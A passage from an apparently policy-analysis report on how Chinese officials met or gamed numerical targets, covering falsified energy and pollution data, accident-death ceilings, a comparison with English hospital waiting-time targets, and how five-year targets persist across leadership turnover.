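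Ma and Zheng (2018), in *Biased data revisions*, compared revisions by provinces that had reason to adjust their figures with revisions by a control group. Some provinces in the first group had revised their base-year energy use upward, which helped them meet their 2010 targets on paper. Ma and Zheng blame the one-vote veto for the temptation to adjust figures. They also note that provinces report their own statistics and that checks on revisions of historical data are particularly weak.

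Inflating GDP benefited officials by making growth look faster and energy intensity look lower. To estimate the extent of the inflation, Zhang and colleagues used satellite images of night-time lights, which brighten as an economy grows. They estimated each province's growth as a weighted average of the official figure (85%) and the growth implied by the lights (15%). By this measure, energy intensity still fell substantially in every province they studied, but about half missed their targets by 2 points or more. Tianjin and Liaoning had two of the largest gaps. In 2017 and 2018, local governments in both places and in Inner Mongolia admitted that some of their past GDP data were fraudulent.

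The exact shortfalls are unreliable because Zhang and colleagues calculated official growth by adding the percentage fall in energy intensity to the percentage rise in energy use, which works only for small changes. For Tianjin, where energy use rose by 66.92% and energy intensity fell by 21%, this gives growth of 87.92%. The correct figure is 1.6692/0.79 − 1, or about 111%. With that correction, their method gives Tianjin a cut of about 16% instead of 13%, still well short of 20%.

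Firms also made false claims about closing old plants. National auditors examined power, steel and cement companies in 20 provinces for the years 2007 to 2009. Jin and colleagues report that 121 steel companies, 54 cement companies and eight power companies had overstated their closures. The steel companies accounted for 23.5 million tonnes of iron-making capacity, equal to nearly a quarter of the closures planned nationwide.

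### Blue-sky days

Cities reported their air quality every day, which gives researchers far more data to test than one result per province every five years. Until 2012 the authorities summed up each day's pollution in an index, and a day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". In the 11th plan period, a city's share of blue-sky days, p, determined its air-quality points in a yearly national assessment:

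points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%.

A city with at least 85% blue-sky days got the full 20 points, and one with less than 30% got none. Between those levels, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* explains that a city also needed 80% blue-sky days from 2003, and 85% from 2007, to qualify for the "national environmental protection model city" award. The study found a break in the reported index at the blue-sky threshold in data from 37 large cities.

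In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) extended the test to 113 cities for 2001-2010. They obtained confidential data on each pollutant's concentration. These data matter because the index formula can itself create a break at 100 for some gases. In 61 cities, days with slightly too much PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) were suspiciously rare compared with days just inside the limit. Chance alone would have produced about six such cities. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not.

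A break like this is better evidence of falsification than the bunching in the provincial energy table. Ghanem and Zhang divide a city's pollution on a given day into a part that officials control and a part they do not:

C = C̄ + Cᵥ.

Officials can lower C̄ by closing factories, which moves many days below the limit. But Cᵥ depends on things like the wind, so the readings still scatter smoothly on both sides, and there should be nearly as many days just above the limit as just below it. A sharp drop in the number of days right at the limit suggests that someone changed readings after seeing them.

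Suspicious readings were more common on days with good visibility and little wind, which suggests that officials chose their days carefully. Wind had not cleared the air on those days, but residents could see far enough that a good reading would not surprise them. A city could lower its reported PM10 level without inventing a number, by dropping its dirtiest hours and blaming faulty equipment, because a valid daily average for PM10 needed only 12 hours of data, compared with 18 for the gases.

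The test can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because this shifts the whole distribution and leaves no break. It also doesn't show on how many days officials changed the readings. A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that officials manipulated 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

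### Monitors that report to Beijing

Before 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. The government then built an automated network at an expected cost of more than 2 billion yuan. It told 74 cities to join by January 2013, another 116 by January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but the readings now went to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. A daily average also needed 20 hours of data instead of 12.

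*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Satellite measurements did not change, so the air had not got worse. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for their deadline, which suggests that it was not caused by cities switching early in a convenient season.

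Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more, while the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption was at most weakly related to under-reporting. This suggests that pressure to report clean air mattered more than officials' general honesty.

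The size of the jumps also suggests that the earlier tests missed much of the misreporting, because they could detect it only near the blue-sky limit. Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the important thresholds after automation.

The false readings had probably affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after a city's monitors were automated, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

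This is one of the clearest successes in the literature on Chinese statistics. It would be harder to repeat for energy intensity, which is energy use per unit of GDP. A machine can measure the particles in the air at a fixed point, but no instrument can measure a province's GDP, which is compiled from the accounts of thousands of firms.

### Cotton, water and contracts

Automation stopped local officials from editing the readings, but they could still tamper with the monitors. In late October 2016 the authorities arrested five environmental officials in the central city of Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). The cotton filtered the air before the instrument measured it. Officials sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became too low to be believable and put it back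 when pollution rose. Officials elsewhere sprayed water near the sensors to remove particles from the air.

To keep local officials away from the monitors, the environment ministry hired six private firms to run them from 2016. The ministry divided the country's cities into 12 lots and gave each firm two. It usually split a province between two firms, probably so that it could compare their readings. It paid the firms itself so that they would not depend on the cities.

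The cities found another way to pay the six firms. For *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus had signed with the firms, mostly for monitoring stations outside the national network. Once a firm took over a city's monitors, the chance that the city gave it such a contract in any given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose Party secretary would be 57 or younger at the next political turnover and so could still hope for promotion.

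After a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm, reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite readings around the same stations showed no significant change. Inspectors also penalised polluters within 15 kilometres of a station less often, relative to those 30 to 45 kilometres away. Officials have less reason to act against the large factories next to a monitor if it reports clean air.

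Fisman and colleagues have no record of an explicit bargain. The cities also chose when to sign, so a city might have signed a contract when its air was improving anyway. But reported pollution did not drift downwards before the contracts, and a real improvement should have appeared in the satellite data. Those data are less precise, though, and could miss a small improvement. By a rough calculation for the more polluted cities, the contracts cancelled most or all of the improvement that real-time monitoring had brought.

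The ministry could have barred the firms from taking other work in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues know of no public explanation for why it didn't, and suggest that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding.

### Inspectors and penalties

In 2015 the environment ministry announced a two-year investigation into the manipulation of air data and said that some local officials had tampered with or made up their figures (Dialogue Earth, 2015). In December 2016 China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with pollution monitors a crime. The following spring, Caixin Global reported that central inspections of northern China had still found officials who put economic development ahead of clean air and state-owned enterprises that showed little respect for local environmental checks. The inspections also exposed a new trade of consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions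 data.

Officials who faked economic statistics could receive lighter punishments. When investigators found fabricated figures in Suzhou district, they held the mayor, the deputy mayor and the heads of the district statistics bureau responsible, among others. *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (Song, 2017) reports that the penalties ranged from warnings to demotion. The leader of a National Bureau of Statistics survey team was also punished, so central statisticians posted to a locality are not immune to local pressure.

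Such survey teams may still help. Nian compared counties with and without them, before and after a 2009 reform. In counties with teams, the gap between reported growth and the growth implied by night lights shrank by 0.58 percentage points relative to the others. This is a modest improvement, equal to about a twentieth of the growth these counties typically reported.

*Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (2020) describes local officials who still faked performance data despite more monitoring and verification. The rules are strict enough. The energy-reporting forms for 2026, in Shanghai's *能源统计报表制度*, begin with the article of the Statistics Law that forbids firms and government bodies to supply untrue or incomplete data, but firms still report their own data.

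Under the carbon measures of April 2026, a province caught in serious falsification gets the same failing grade as one that exceeds its limit on coal or oil. This should deter a province that expects to pass honestly, but it does much less to deter one that is about to exceed a limit. If its officials falsify the figures and nobody notices, the province passes. If they are caught, it gets the failing grade it would have received anyway. The only added risk is disciplinary action against the officials themselves, which may be a strong deterrent but depends on investigators proving who changed the figures.

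### English hospitals

England provides a useful comparison for judging whether all this is peculiar to a one-party state, where officials answer only to their superiors and newspapers cannot freely investigate them. In the 2000s, England's elected government ran the public health service in a similar way, setting hospitals numerical targets, above all for waiting times, and putting managers under heavy pressure to meet them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as combining targets with "an element of terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

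The approach worked, at least on waiting times. Nicholas Timmins, a writer quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that it made managers concentrate on waiting, and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" as a result.

British public services also gamed their targets. *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to look for the three classic responses to Soviet targets, and found all of them. Managers held back good results for fear of a tougher target next year, aimed for the target and no further, and neglected whatever the targets left out. Some ambulance services "corrected" their response times to just under the eight-minute limit for life-threatening emergencies, much as Chinese cities did with pollution readings slightly over the limit.

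Elections and a free press did not prevent gaming in England. In both England and China, managers faced high stakes and a sharp line between passing and failing, and the organisations being assessed supplied the figures. The comparison does not show that gaming was equally common in both countries. English patients also knew how long they had waited, whereas residents of Xi'an could not measure the particles in the air themselves.

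In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood argue that few things in health care can be measured as well as waiting times. Measures such as death rates are imperfect and raise many false alarms, and for most of the quality of care there are no usable data. When a hospital reports that it has met its targets, they write, neither the government nor the public can tell whether it did well at everything, did well on the targets but badly on the rest, met the targets in a way that defeated their purpose, or missed them and hid the fact. Zhejiang's reported cut of 20.01% leaves open the same four possibilities.

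## Limits on accidental deaths tied to promotion

In 2004 China began giving every province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, called a death ceiling. Leaders of a province that exceeded it could lose their chance of promotion. The death ceiling is the closest precedent among China's targets for a binding AI safety target, because it requires officials to prevent harmful events that mostly happen inside firms they do not run. Death counts should also be harder to fake than energy savings, because each death leaves a body and usually a bereaved family.

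### Who set the ceilings

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, trace the system to a State Council decision of 9 January 2004, which followed a series of severe and well-publicised accidents. The decision called for national and local safety targets, and for a safety record comparable to that of other middle-income countries by 2020. The State Council's Work Safety Commission, usually headed by a vice-premier, then asked for a 2.5% cut in accidental deaths that year. The Commission and the national regulator, the State Administration of Work Safety, set a ceiling on these deaths for each province and let the provinces decide how to stay under it.

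Each province had several ceilings at once. One covered all accidental deaths, and others covered industries such as coal mining, construction, fireworks and railways. Separate ceilings covered deaths in workplace accidents that killed at least three people and in those that killed at least ten. The ceilings for fires and road accidents included victims who were not at work.

*Death versus GDP!* (Chan and Gao 2012) reports that the regulator's head, Wang Xianzheng, left road accidents out in 2004 because he saw no proper way to add up crashes with different causes. They were added a year later and made up nearly 80% of the deaths under the overall ceiling. A governor trying to stay under that ceiling could therefore gain more from policing lorries than from inspecting mines.

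Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed the figures beside the ceilings. Fisman and Wang collected these figures for 2005 to 2012. The table shows the averages for a province in one year and the highest result in any province.

| Category | Deaths | Share of ceiling | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2,961 | 94% | 137% |
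| Road | 2,280 | 93% | 147% |
| Industry, commerce and non-coal mining | 391 | 94% | 138% |
| Coal mining | 125 | 82% | 200% |
| Railways | 105 | 80% | 200% |
| Accidents with three or more deaths | 54 | 97% | 200% |
| Fire | 43 | 94% | 200% |
| Agriculture | 13 | 72% | 200% |

The ceilings were binding on provincial leaders, but mayors and county heads are closer to the mines and building sites. In 2005 Guangdong became the first province to adopt a "no safety, no promotion" rule. It divided its ceiling among its cities and made local officials' promotion depend on staying under their share. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provincial-level governments had such a rule.

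### A break at the ceiling

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or roughly 8% a year. To find out whether officials had manipulated the figures, Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths in each category by its ceiling. A province passes in a category if this ratio is 1 or less.

They then used a density test, which sorts the results into narrow bands and counts how many fall in each. The test fits one line to the counts below 1 and another to the counts above, then compares the heights of the two lines at 1. As with the cities' blue-sky days, the lines should roughly meet if nobody manipulates the figures.

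For all accidents together, the lines did not meet at the ceiling, because results just over it were far rarer than results just under it. The gap was 2.72, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. If the gap is measured in logarithms, as is normal for this test, results just under the ceiling were about 15 times as common as those just over it. Every other category also had a statistically significant break.

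The provinces' cumulative death counts at the end of September mostly showed no break at three quarters of the yearly ceiling. Coal was the exception, but its sharper break was at the full ceiling, which many provinces had nearly reached by then. So whatever officials did to stay under the limit, they did mostly in the last three months of the year.

Officials could have stayed under their ceilings partly by honest means, such as closing dangerous mines in November, just as other officials switched off steel mills to save energy. But the real number of deaths is hard to control precisely. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 expects 108 deaths in December. If the deaths are independent of each other, the actual number will typically differ from 108 by about 10, the square root of 108. Accidents that kill several people at once make the number less predictable still. A province that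 relied only on safety measures and aimed for exactly 1,300 would exceed the ceiling about half the time. If it aimed lower, it would usually pass, but its results would become gradually less common towards the ceiling, with no sudden drop there.

The break was smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths. Fisman and Wang suggest these are harder to hide or reclassify. A burning building attracts a crowd, while one worker's fall on a building site may have few witnesses.

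### How to move a death out of the count

Officials could reclassify some deaths without hiding them. Fisman and Wang cite a 2007 report in the newspaper Southern Weekly that a crash victim's death counted towards the road ceiling if it occurred within seven days, and as a natural death if it occurred later. Officials close to their ceiling in December therefore had a reason to pay for a few more days of intensive care, which may have helped some of the victims.

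Local governments also had some discretion over which deaths to count as workplace deaths. In October 2007 the regulator issued a note specifying which deaths to include, such as those at unlicensed firms. The note had no legal force, and the regulator's need to issue it suggests that some local governments had been leaving such deaths out.

The official death counts were also suspiciously low from the start. In 2005 China reported 98,738 road deaths, or 7.6 per 100,000 people, about half the American rate. Its reported rate of workplace deaths, 1.8 per 100,000 people, was almost identical to the American one. Yet in the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said Chinese workers were well over ten times as likely as American workers to die on the job. If he is right, the official count missed most workplace deaths.

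In the same interview, Fisman said of the break at the ceiling that he and Wang were claiming only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, not that deaths went unreported.

### What the promotion rules added

Fisman and Wang also tested whether "no safety, no promotion" rules helped provinces stay under their ceilings. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of exceeding a ceiling = β·Rule + γ·(growth ÷ growth target) + fixed differences.

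Rule is 1 once a province has adopted a promotion rule and 0 before. The fixed differences serve the same purpose as in Stoerk's sulphur dioxide study, so β is the change in a province's chance of failing, relative to other provinces, once it adopted the rule.

Without a rule, provinces exceeded 19% of their ceilings. Among the 15 provinces that adopted one during these years, the rule was associated with a chance of exceeding a ceiling that was about 10 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly half. The estimate is imprecise. If the rules had no effect, a result at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. In a simpler analysis that includes every province, the reduction is 5 points and the evidence is weaker.

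Even if the effect is real, it may not reflect fewer deaths. Provinces with and without the rule looked almost the same among results well below the ceiling. They differed just below it, where the rule seems to have turned narrow failures into passes. Mayors who face the same penalty as their governor have more reason to inspect mines, but also more reason to help him manipulate the figures, a possibility Fisman and Wang raise.

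Provinces that beat their growth targets were less likely to exceed their death ceilings, even though pushing for output might be expected to cause more accidents. Well-run provinces may do better at both, or officials who make one figure look better than it is may do the same with the other.

### The ratchet effect

Officials usually didn't report totals far below the ceiling, even if they could move deaths out of the count. Three possible reasons are that a very low figure might prompt an audit, that each additional death may be harder to reclassify than the last, and that a very good year could lead to a lower ceiling the next year (the ratchet effect).

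Fisman and Wang found that the regulator did tighten ceilings in this way. In the raw data, a province's ceiling followed its previous year's reported deaths almost one for one. Their more demanding estimate separates the influence of last year's deaths (D) from that of last year's ceiling (C):

log Cₜ = 0.549·log Dₜ₋₁ + 0.059·log Cₜ₋₁ + fixed differences.

By this estimate, a province that reports 10% fewer deaths gets a ceiling about 5.6% lower than it otherwise would (0.9^0.549 ≈ 0.944), and its previous ceiling has little effect on the new one.

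Suppose a province would normally have 1,300 deaths and a ceiling of 1,300, but reports 1,170. Its next ceiling is about 1,227. If its mines have become safer for good, it will have 1,170 deaths again and pass. If it was just lucky, it will return to 1,300 and fail by 73. If its officials reclassified 130 deaths, they must now reclassify at least 73 to pass. The ratchet therefore penalizes luck and manipulation more than lasting improvement, although the regulator can't tell the three apart from the total.

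Fisman and Wang found no clear evidence that officials added deaths to the count in good years to keep the next year's ceiling high. They checked the one category with data from before 2004, which covers industry, commerce and non-coal mining. If officials had been padding the count in good years, large falls in deaths should have become rarer under the ceilings. But about a quarter of the yearly changes were falls of 10% or more both before and after the ceilings began in 2004, while increases became rarer. Fisman and Wang also knew of no clear story of officials inventing deaths.

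This makes widespread padding unlikely, but the test could miss some of it. If the ceilings also made workplaces safer, large falls in deaths should have become more common, and padding could have cancelled out that increase. Officials may also have cared little about the next ceiling because they expected to be in another post by then.

### Did fewer people die?

Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out a real improvement in safety. A province might have prevented many deaths and then reclassified a few to get under the limit, and the data would show the same break. They had no reliable figures on safety spending or industrial output to tell whether this had happened.

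Manipulation would have to be extensive to explain the whole decline. If the true number of deaths had stayed the same, the share that officials reported would have had to fall by almost half, for example from 60% to 33%. *Work safety* (2021), by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group with no reason to flatter the government, calls China "undeniably a safer place to work" than ten years earlier. Chan and Gao count the decline as evidence that the ceilings worked, but they also link the ceilings to more dishonest reporting and to fluctuations in very serious accidents.

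In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Liu (2023) is more sceptical. Liu assembled records of 13,350 fatal accidents from July 2000 to the end of 2005 and compared changes in provinces affected by the ceilings with changes in a comparison group. Reported deaths fell by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. The fall came entirely from non-road accidents, in which deaths fell by about 42%.

Liu's explanation is that officials competing for promotion have reason to expose accidents their rivals hide. Officials report road crashes truthfully because they happen in public, but can more safely leave out deaths inside factories. If Liu is right, this is an unusual case of competition for promotion making some figures more accurate.

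A real improvement in safety might also have shown up mainly off the roads, because a county can close a dangerous mine but not a highway. The estimate for road deaths is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost half. When Liu counted deaths by month instead of by year, the overall decline almost disappeared, perhaps because a fifth of the monthly figures were missing.

Liu also looked at accidents with two or three deaths. A local government could keep an accident out of the more serious category by reporting two deaths instead of three. If governments had often done this, reported two-death accidents should have become more common. Their number did not rise, and three-death accidents fell. If officials were hiding deaths, they may have left out whole accidents more often than they underreported the deaths in each one.

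The central government may not have cared much whether the reported fall in deaths was real. Fisman and Wang suggest that if it mainly wanted to limit public discontent, falling figures could have helped whether or not fewer people died in the mines.

### After 2012

The regulator stopped publishing the provincial deaths and ceilings at the end of 2011. It gave Fisman and Wang the year-end figures for 2012 on request, but it had not collected figures for the third quarter of that year, citing the forthcoming Party congress. The ceilings were still in force when Fisman and Wang wrote in 2017, but outsiders could no longer repeat their test.

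National totals continued to appear. Xinhua's *Workplace safety improves in China* (2017) gives 41,000 deaths in 2016, 4.1% fewer than the year before, and 32 accidents that killed at least ten people, down 15.8%. But in their reform document of December 2016, the Party leadership and the State Council admitted that they had not effectively curbed the frequency of these accidents.

The government had by then introduced a second kind of limit. *Chinese government to enhance production safety* (2016) describes how the State Council evaluates the provinces each year on accidents, casualties, investment and precautions. A province with a serious accident would fail for the year, whatever its total number of deaths. This rule directs attention to disasters, but it also makes a governor's grade depend more on luck, because a province can fail over one explosion even after a year of careful inspections.

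Provinces have struggled to balance effort and results in their own scoring. Anhui adopted a safety assessment in 2016 and revised it in 2020. According to an official explanation, the province increased the weight of accident control because the original assessment gave too much weight to whether officials had followed the right process and too little to accidents.

*State Council issues five-year plan on safe production* (2017) reports a goal of cutting accidents and deaths by 10% between 2015 and 2020. By the next national work-safety plan, issued in April 2022, deaths had fallen by 38.8%. The new plan set a target of a further 15% cut by 2025, so national planners did not require the previous pace to continue. It also set a target of a 33% cut in deaths per unit of GDP, but meeting the 15% target would meet this one too if the economy grew by 27% over five years, since 0.85/1.27 is 0.67.

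The 2022 plan labels all its targets "expected values", which is close to the language used for anticipatory targets. But it also ties officials' promotions to their safety record and tells governments to apply the one-vote veto strictly. Officials would probably pay more attention to those provisions than to the label.

### Concealed accidents

Hiding an accident can do more harm than falsifying an energy figure, because it can delay the rescue. On 10 January 2021, an explosion at a gold mine in Qixia, in Shandong province, trapped 22 miners. Higher authorities received no report for more than a day. Eleven miners came out alive two weeks later, and at least ten died. The authorities dismissed Qixia's Party secretary and mayor.

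Rules in force since 2007 require firms and local officials to notify the county government of any workplace accident within an hour, and higher levels too if it is serious. The figures used to pass upwards one level at a time. In a 2015 notice on direct accident reporting, the Work Safety Commission's office called the results late and inaccurate. Since January 2016, county regulators have entered accidents directly into a national system. This stops cities and provinces from altering the numbers, but county regulators could still enter false ones. When the government automated its air-quality monitors, it stopped local officials from entering the data at all.

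The heaviest penalties fall on individuals. Under the Work Safety Law as revised in 2021, the head of a firm who conceals an accident or reports it late can lose his post and be fined 60% to 100% of a year's income. The Criminal Law allows up to seven years in prison, but only if the concealment delayed the rescue. Officials who conceal accidents face disciplinary action and, in serious cases, prosecution.

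Firms can also face joint sanctions, in which several government agencies penalise them at once. The 2017 rules on joint sanctions for safety violations apply to firms that conceal an accident and to firms responsible for any accident with at least three deaths. The sanctions therefore give a firm good reason to report an accident that killed one worker. If the accident killed four, the firm faces the sanctions even if it reports honestly, so only the other penalties can deter it from concealing the accident.

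Safety failures have carried very small penalties in some local officials' assessments. On a 2017 safety score sheet from Hunan, the penalty for concealing an accident with three or more deaths was two points and the loss of eligibility for awards. The penalty for failing to get an annual inspection plan approved and carried out was one point.

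## Whether targets carry priorities from one plan to the next

A death ceiling lasts one year, so a governor can meet it without planning beyond December. China's climate goals extend to 2060, but the mayors and Party secretaries who do much of the work usually leave a post after three or four years. Five-year plans let planners turn a distant goal into a numerical target that each new mayor inherits. However, planners can change the targets, or how they calculate them, every five years.

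### Energy and carbon intensity since 2006

Planners made energy intensity a binding target in every plan from the 11th to the 14th. They added carbon intensity in the 12th and have kept it since. The table gives the required cuts and the results the government reported.

| Plan | Energy intensity target | Result | Carbon intensity target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th (2006-2010) | about 20% | 19.1% | none | |
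| 12th (2011-2015) | 16% | 18.2% | 17% | 20% |
| 13th (2016-2020) | 15% | 13.2% | 18% | 18.8% |
| 14th (2021-2025) | 13.5% | measure changed in 2023 | 18% | 17.7%, on a new measure |
| 15th (2026-2030) | no binding target | | 17% | |

These targets outlasted most of the people who worked on the first of them. Hu Jintao handed the Party leadership to Xi Jinping in 2012, three premiers held office between 2006 and 2025, and most cities changed leaders several times. Over the first three plans, the misses and the overshoot nearly cancelled out. If China had met each energy target exactly, its energy intensity in 2020 would have been about 57.1% of the 2005 level (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.85). The reported results give about 57.4% (0.809 × 0.818 × 0.868).

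The targets did less to change what provinces produce. Most of the provinces furthest behind in mid-2010 were behind again in 2021, under new leaders.

Of the two intensity targets, only carbon intensity is still binding in the 15th plan, but the measures are closely related:

CO₂ / GDP = (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy).

Ma Jun, who heads an environmental research institute in Beijing, told Patel that the switch from energy to carbon targets gives China more room to expand renewable power while tightening control of fossil fuels.

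Whether the planners have also given up on efficiency depends on how fast clean energy grows. Their other binding target raises the non-fossil share of energy from 21.7% to 25%. If coal, oil and gas keep the same proportions among themselves, this lowers carbon per unit of energy by about 4%. Leaving aside emissions from cement and chemicals, energy intensity would then have to fall by about 13% to deliver the 17% cut in carbon intensity, which is close to the old target of 13.5%. Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, an analysis for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, that the non-fossil share would have to reach 29% if energy demand grew by about 2.5% a year. In that case, with economic growth of 4.5% to 5%, energy intensity would fall by only 9% to 11%, and clean energy would have to provide the rest of the cut in carbon intensity.

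### Farmland and births

Farmland protection has lasted just as long. The 11th plan required China to keep at least 120 million hectares of farmland, a minimum that officials call the red line, and farmland stayed on the binding list in the 12th and 13th plans. Grain production capacity replaced it in the 14th plan's table of main indicators, but the government kept the red line. In 2022 the central leadership's annual policy document on agriculture required the provinces to sign letters of responsibility for farmland, backed by a one-vote veto and lifelong accountability. A target can therefore leave the table without becoming less important.

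The farmland figures also show that a new measurement can make a target easier to meet even if nobody falsifies anything. China's second national land survey found about 135 million hectares in 2009, some 13.6 million more than existing records showed. Officials attributed the difference to better surveying and to changes to rural taxes, which had previously given farmers a reason to declare less land. The third survey found about 128 million hectares in 2019. China had lost more than 7 million hectares in ten years but was still well above the red line, because the second survey had raised the recorded area so much.

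The birth limits lasted longer than they should have. The national one-child policy took shape around 1980, and by the early 1990s Chinese women were having fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep a population stable in the long run. Planners still set a binding limit on total population in 2006, of 1.36 billion for 2010, and another in the 12th plan, of 1.39 billion for 2015. The government let all couples have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. The population began to shrink in 2022. The 15th plan has an indicator for nursery enrolment but no indicator that limits births.

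China's birth-limit policy had a large staff, income from fines and a place in officials' evaluations, all of which probably made it harder to end. A mayor could be punished for too many births but not for too few. Features that keep a useful target in place when leaders change also keep it in place after it has stopped being useful. A review at the end of each plan helps only if the planners are willing to ask whether they still want the result.

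### Three or four years in post

Eaton and Kostka (2014), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?*, used evidence from below the national level to test the claim that authoritarian governments take a longer view of the environment because their leaders don't have to win elections. They collected career data on 898 former city Party secretaries appointed between 1993 and 2011, and carried out 89 interviews, mostly with leading local officials, in Shanxi, Hunan and Shandong between 2010 and 2012.

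The prescribed term is five years, but the Party secretaries stayed for 3.8 years on average. Only a quarter stayed five years or more, and 23% left within two. Their average stay fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 years between 2002 and 2011. At the later rate, a city changes its Party secretary about one and a half times during each five-year plan, so two or three people typically share responsibility for one five-year target.

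The Party moves officials deliberately, because a leader who never stays long is less likely to side with local interests against Beijing, and each newcomer can tell superiors what his predecessor did. Officials also carry contacts and ideas from one place to another. In one Shanxi county, the head of environmental protection had previously worked in the coal bureau, and his staff said it helped that he knew the mine owners.

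But leaders who expect to move on soon prefer projects that produce visible results before they go. Eaton and Kostka found many leaders who spent heavily on planting trees, which quickly raised forest-cover figures, while putting off the slow work of moving the economy away from coal and heavy industry. A county in Shandong planned to build a sewage plant in every town to reduce water pollution. The head of its environmental bureau thought it would be cheaper to enlarge the existing plant and improve the pipes, but said that a plant for each town sounded better to superiors. Later leaders would have to pay to run the new plants.

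Some leaders left the targets to their successors. An official in Chenzhou, Hunan, said that leaders with two years left in the locality sometimes chose low energy-saving targets for the start of a plan. He said this was one reason the emphasis moved from five-year to annual targets under the 12th plan. In 2022, the government restored some of the freedom to delay savings when it decided to assess energy intensity over the whole of the 14th plan.

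Datong, a coal-dependent city in Shanxi, shows how much the length of a leader's stay might matter. Before 2008, its leaders stayed 2.9 years on average, and a city official said they used the city as a springboard to promotion. Geng Yanbo, who became mayor in 2008, had asked for at least five years to make a lasting change. He rebuilt the old city to attract tourists, a project that could end up costing 50 billion yuan, when the city's yearly revenue was 14 billion.

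In Xiaoyi, recent Party secretaries had stayed in office an average of 8.3 years and mayors 6.2, about twice as long as in other counties of the same municipality. The mayor usually became the next Party secretary. Xiaoyi's leaders spent seven years working towards a national designation for places running out of coal. They won it in 2009, and it brought 200 million yuan from the central government. They also persuaded coal companies to invest in other industries, probably partly because investors didn't expect the next leader to change course.

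Xiaoyi is only one county, and superiors may have left its leaders in place because it was doing well. Datong also complicates the argument, since Geng had asked for a long stay but still hurried, borrowed heavily and left the debts to successors. Five years may be too short to restructure a coal city, or Geng might have hurried in any post.

### What a new leader inherits

New leaders often drop their predecessors' projects, a habit Chinese officials call "new lords, new laws". The city of Baoding, near Beijing, changed its Party secretary 13 times between 2000 and 2010. Each time, local departments waited to see what the newcomer wanted, and important environmental decisions stopped for months or even a year.

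A binding target is harder for a new official to drop, because superiors assign it to the post and will judge the new official on it. The earlier study of sulphur dioxide suggested, on thin evidence, that city leaders enforced pollution rules more steadily through their terms once the target was binding. Eaton and Kostka also cite research in which officials with short tenures were more likely to follow Beijing's orders to curb investment. Frequent moves may therefore help Beijing maintain a target, even as they disrupt the local projects that would meet it cheaply. A new mayor who cancels the previous mayor's plan for cleaner industry must still meet the energy target, with less time left.

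Lifelong liability is meant to make officials care about what happens after they leave a post. Under rules the central authorities issued in 2015, officials responsible for serious environmental damage must answer for it even if they have since moved, been promoted or retired. For example, a mayor who approves a chemical plant beside a river could be held responsible for serious pollution from it after his successor takes over. The authorities also introduced audits of natural resources for leaders who are leaving a post.

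This works best when a clear decision causes obvious harm. It works much less well against a mayor who spends three years planting trees instead of restructuring the steel industry, because investigators can't trace any specific damage to his inaction. If a river becomes polluted over fifteen years, four or five leaders may share the blame, and one of them may by then outrank the investigators. The threat may also lead cautious officials to reject anything risky, including projects that would have helped.

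### How the carbon figure reached 17.7%

Beijing can loosen a target by changing what it measures while keeping the number the same. According to the 15th plan, carbon intensity fell by 17.7% between 2021 and 2025, just short of the 18% target. But Myllyvirta and Schäpe found that the yearly figures the government had published added up to a cut of only 12.4%, close to the 12% that Myllyvirta had calculated using the older method.

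The old measure counted carbon dioxide from energy use. The new one also counts emissions from industrial processes, such as the carbon dioxide that limestone releases when it is heated to make cement. China's property slump reduced cement production, so adding these emissions makes the total grow more slowly.

Officials had explained the shortfall differently. In 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions, and said that China was still "broadly" on track for its 2030 pledge. There is a good argument for the wider measure, since a country cannot reach net zero while ignoring its cement kilns. But planners had set the 18% target for energy emissions alone, and judging it by a measure that includes a shrinking industry changes the test after the target was set, even if the new measure is better. Myllyvirta told Patel that the revision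 was probably "opportunistic".

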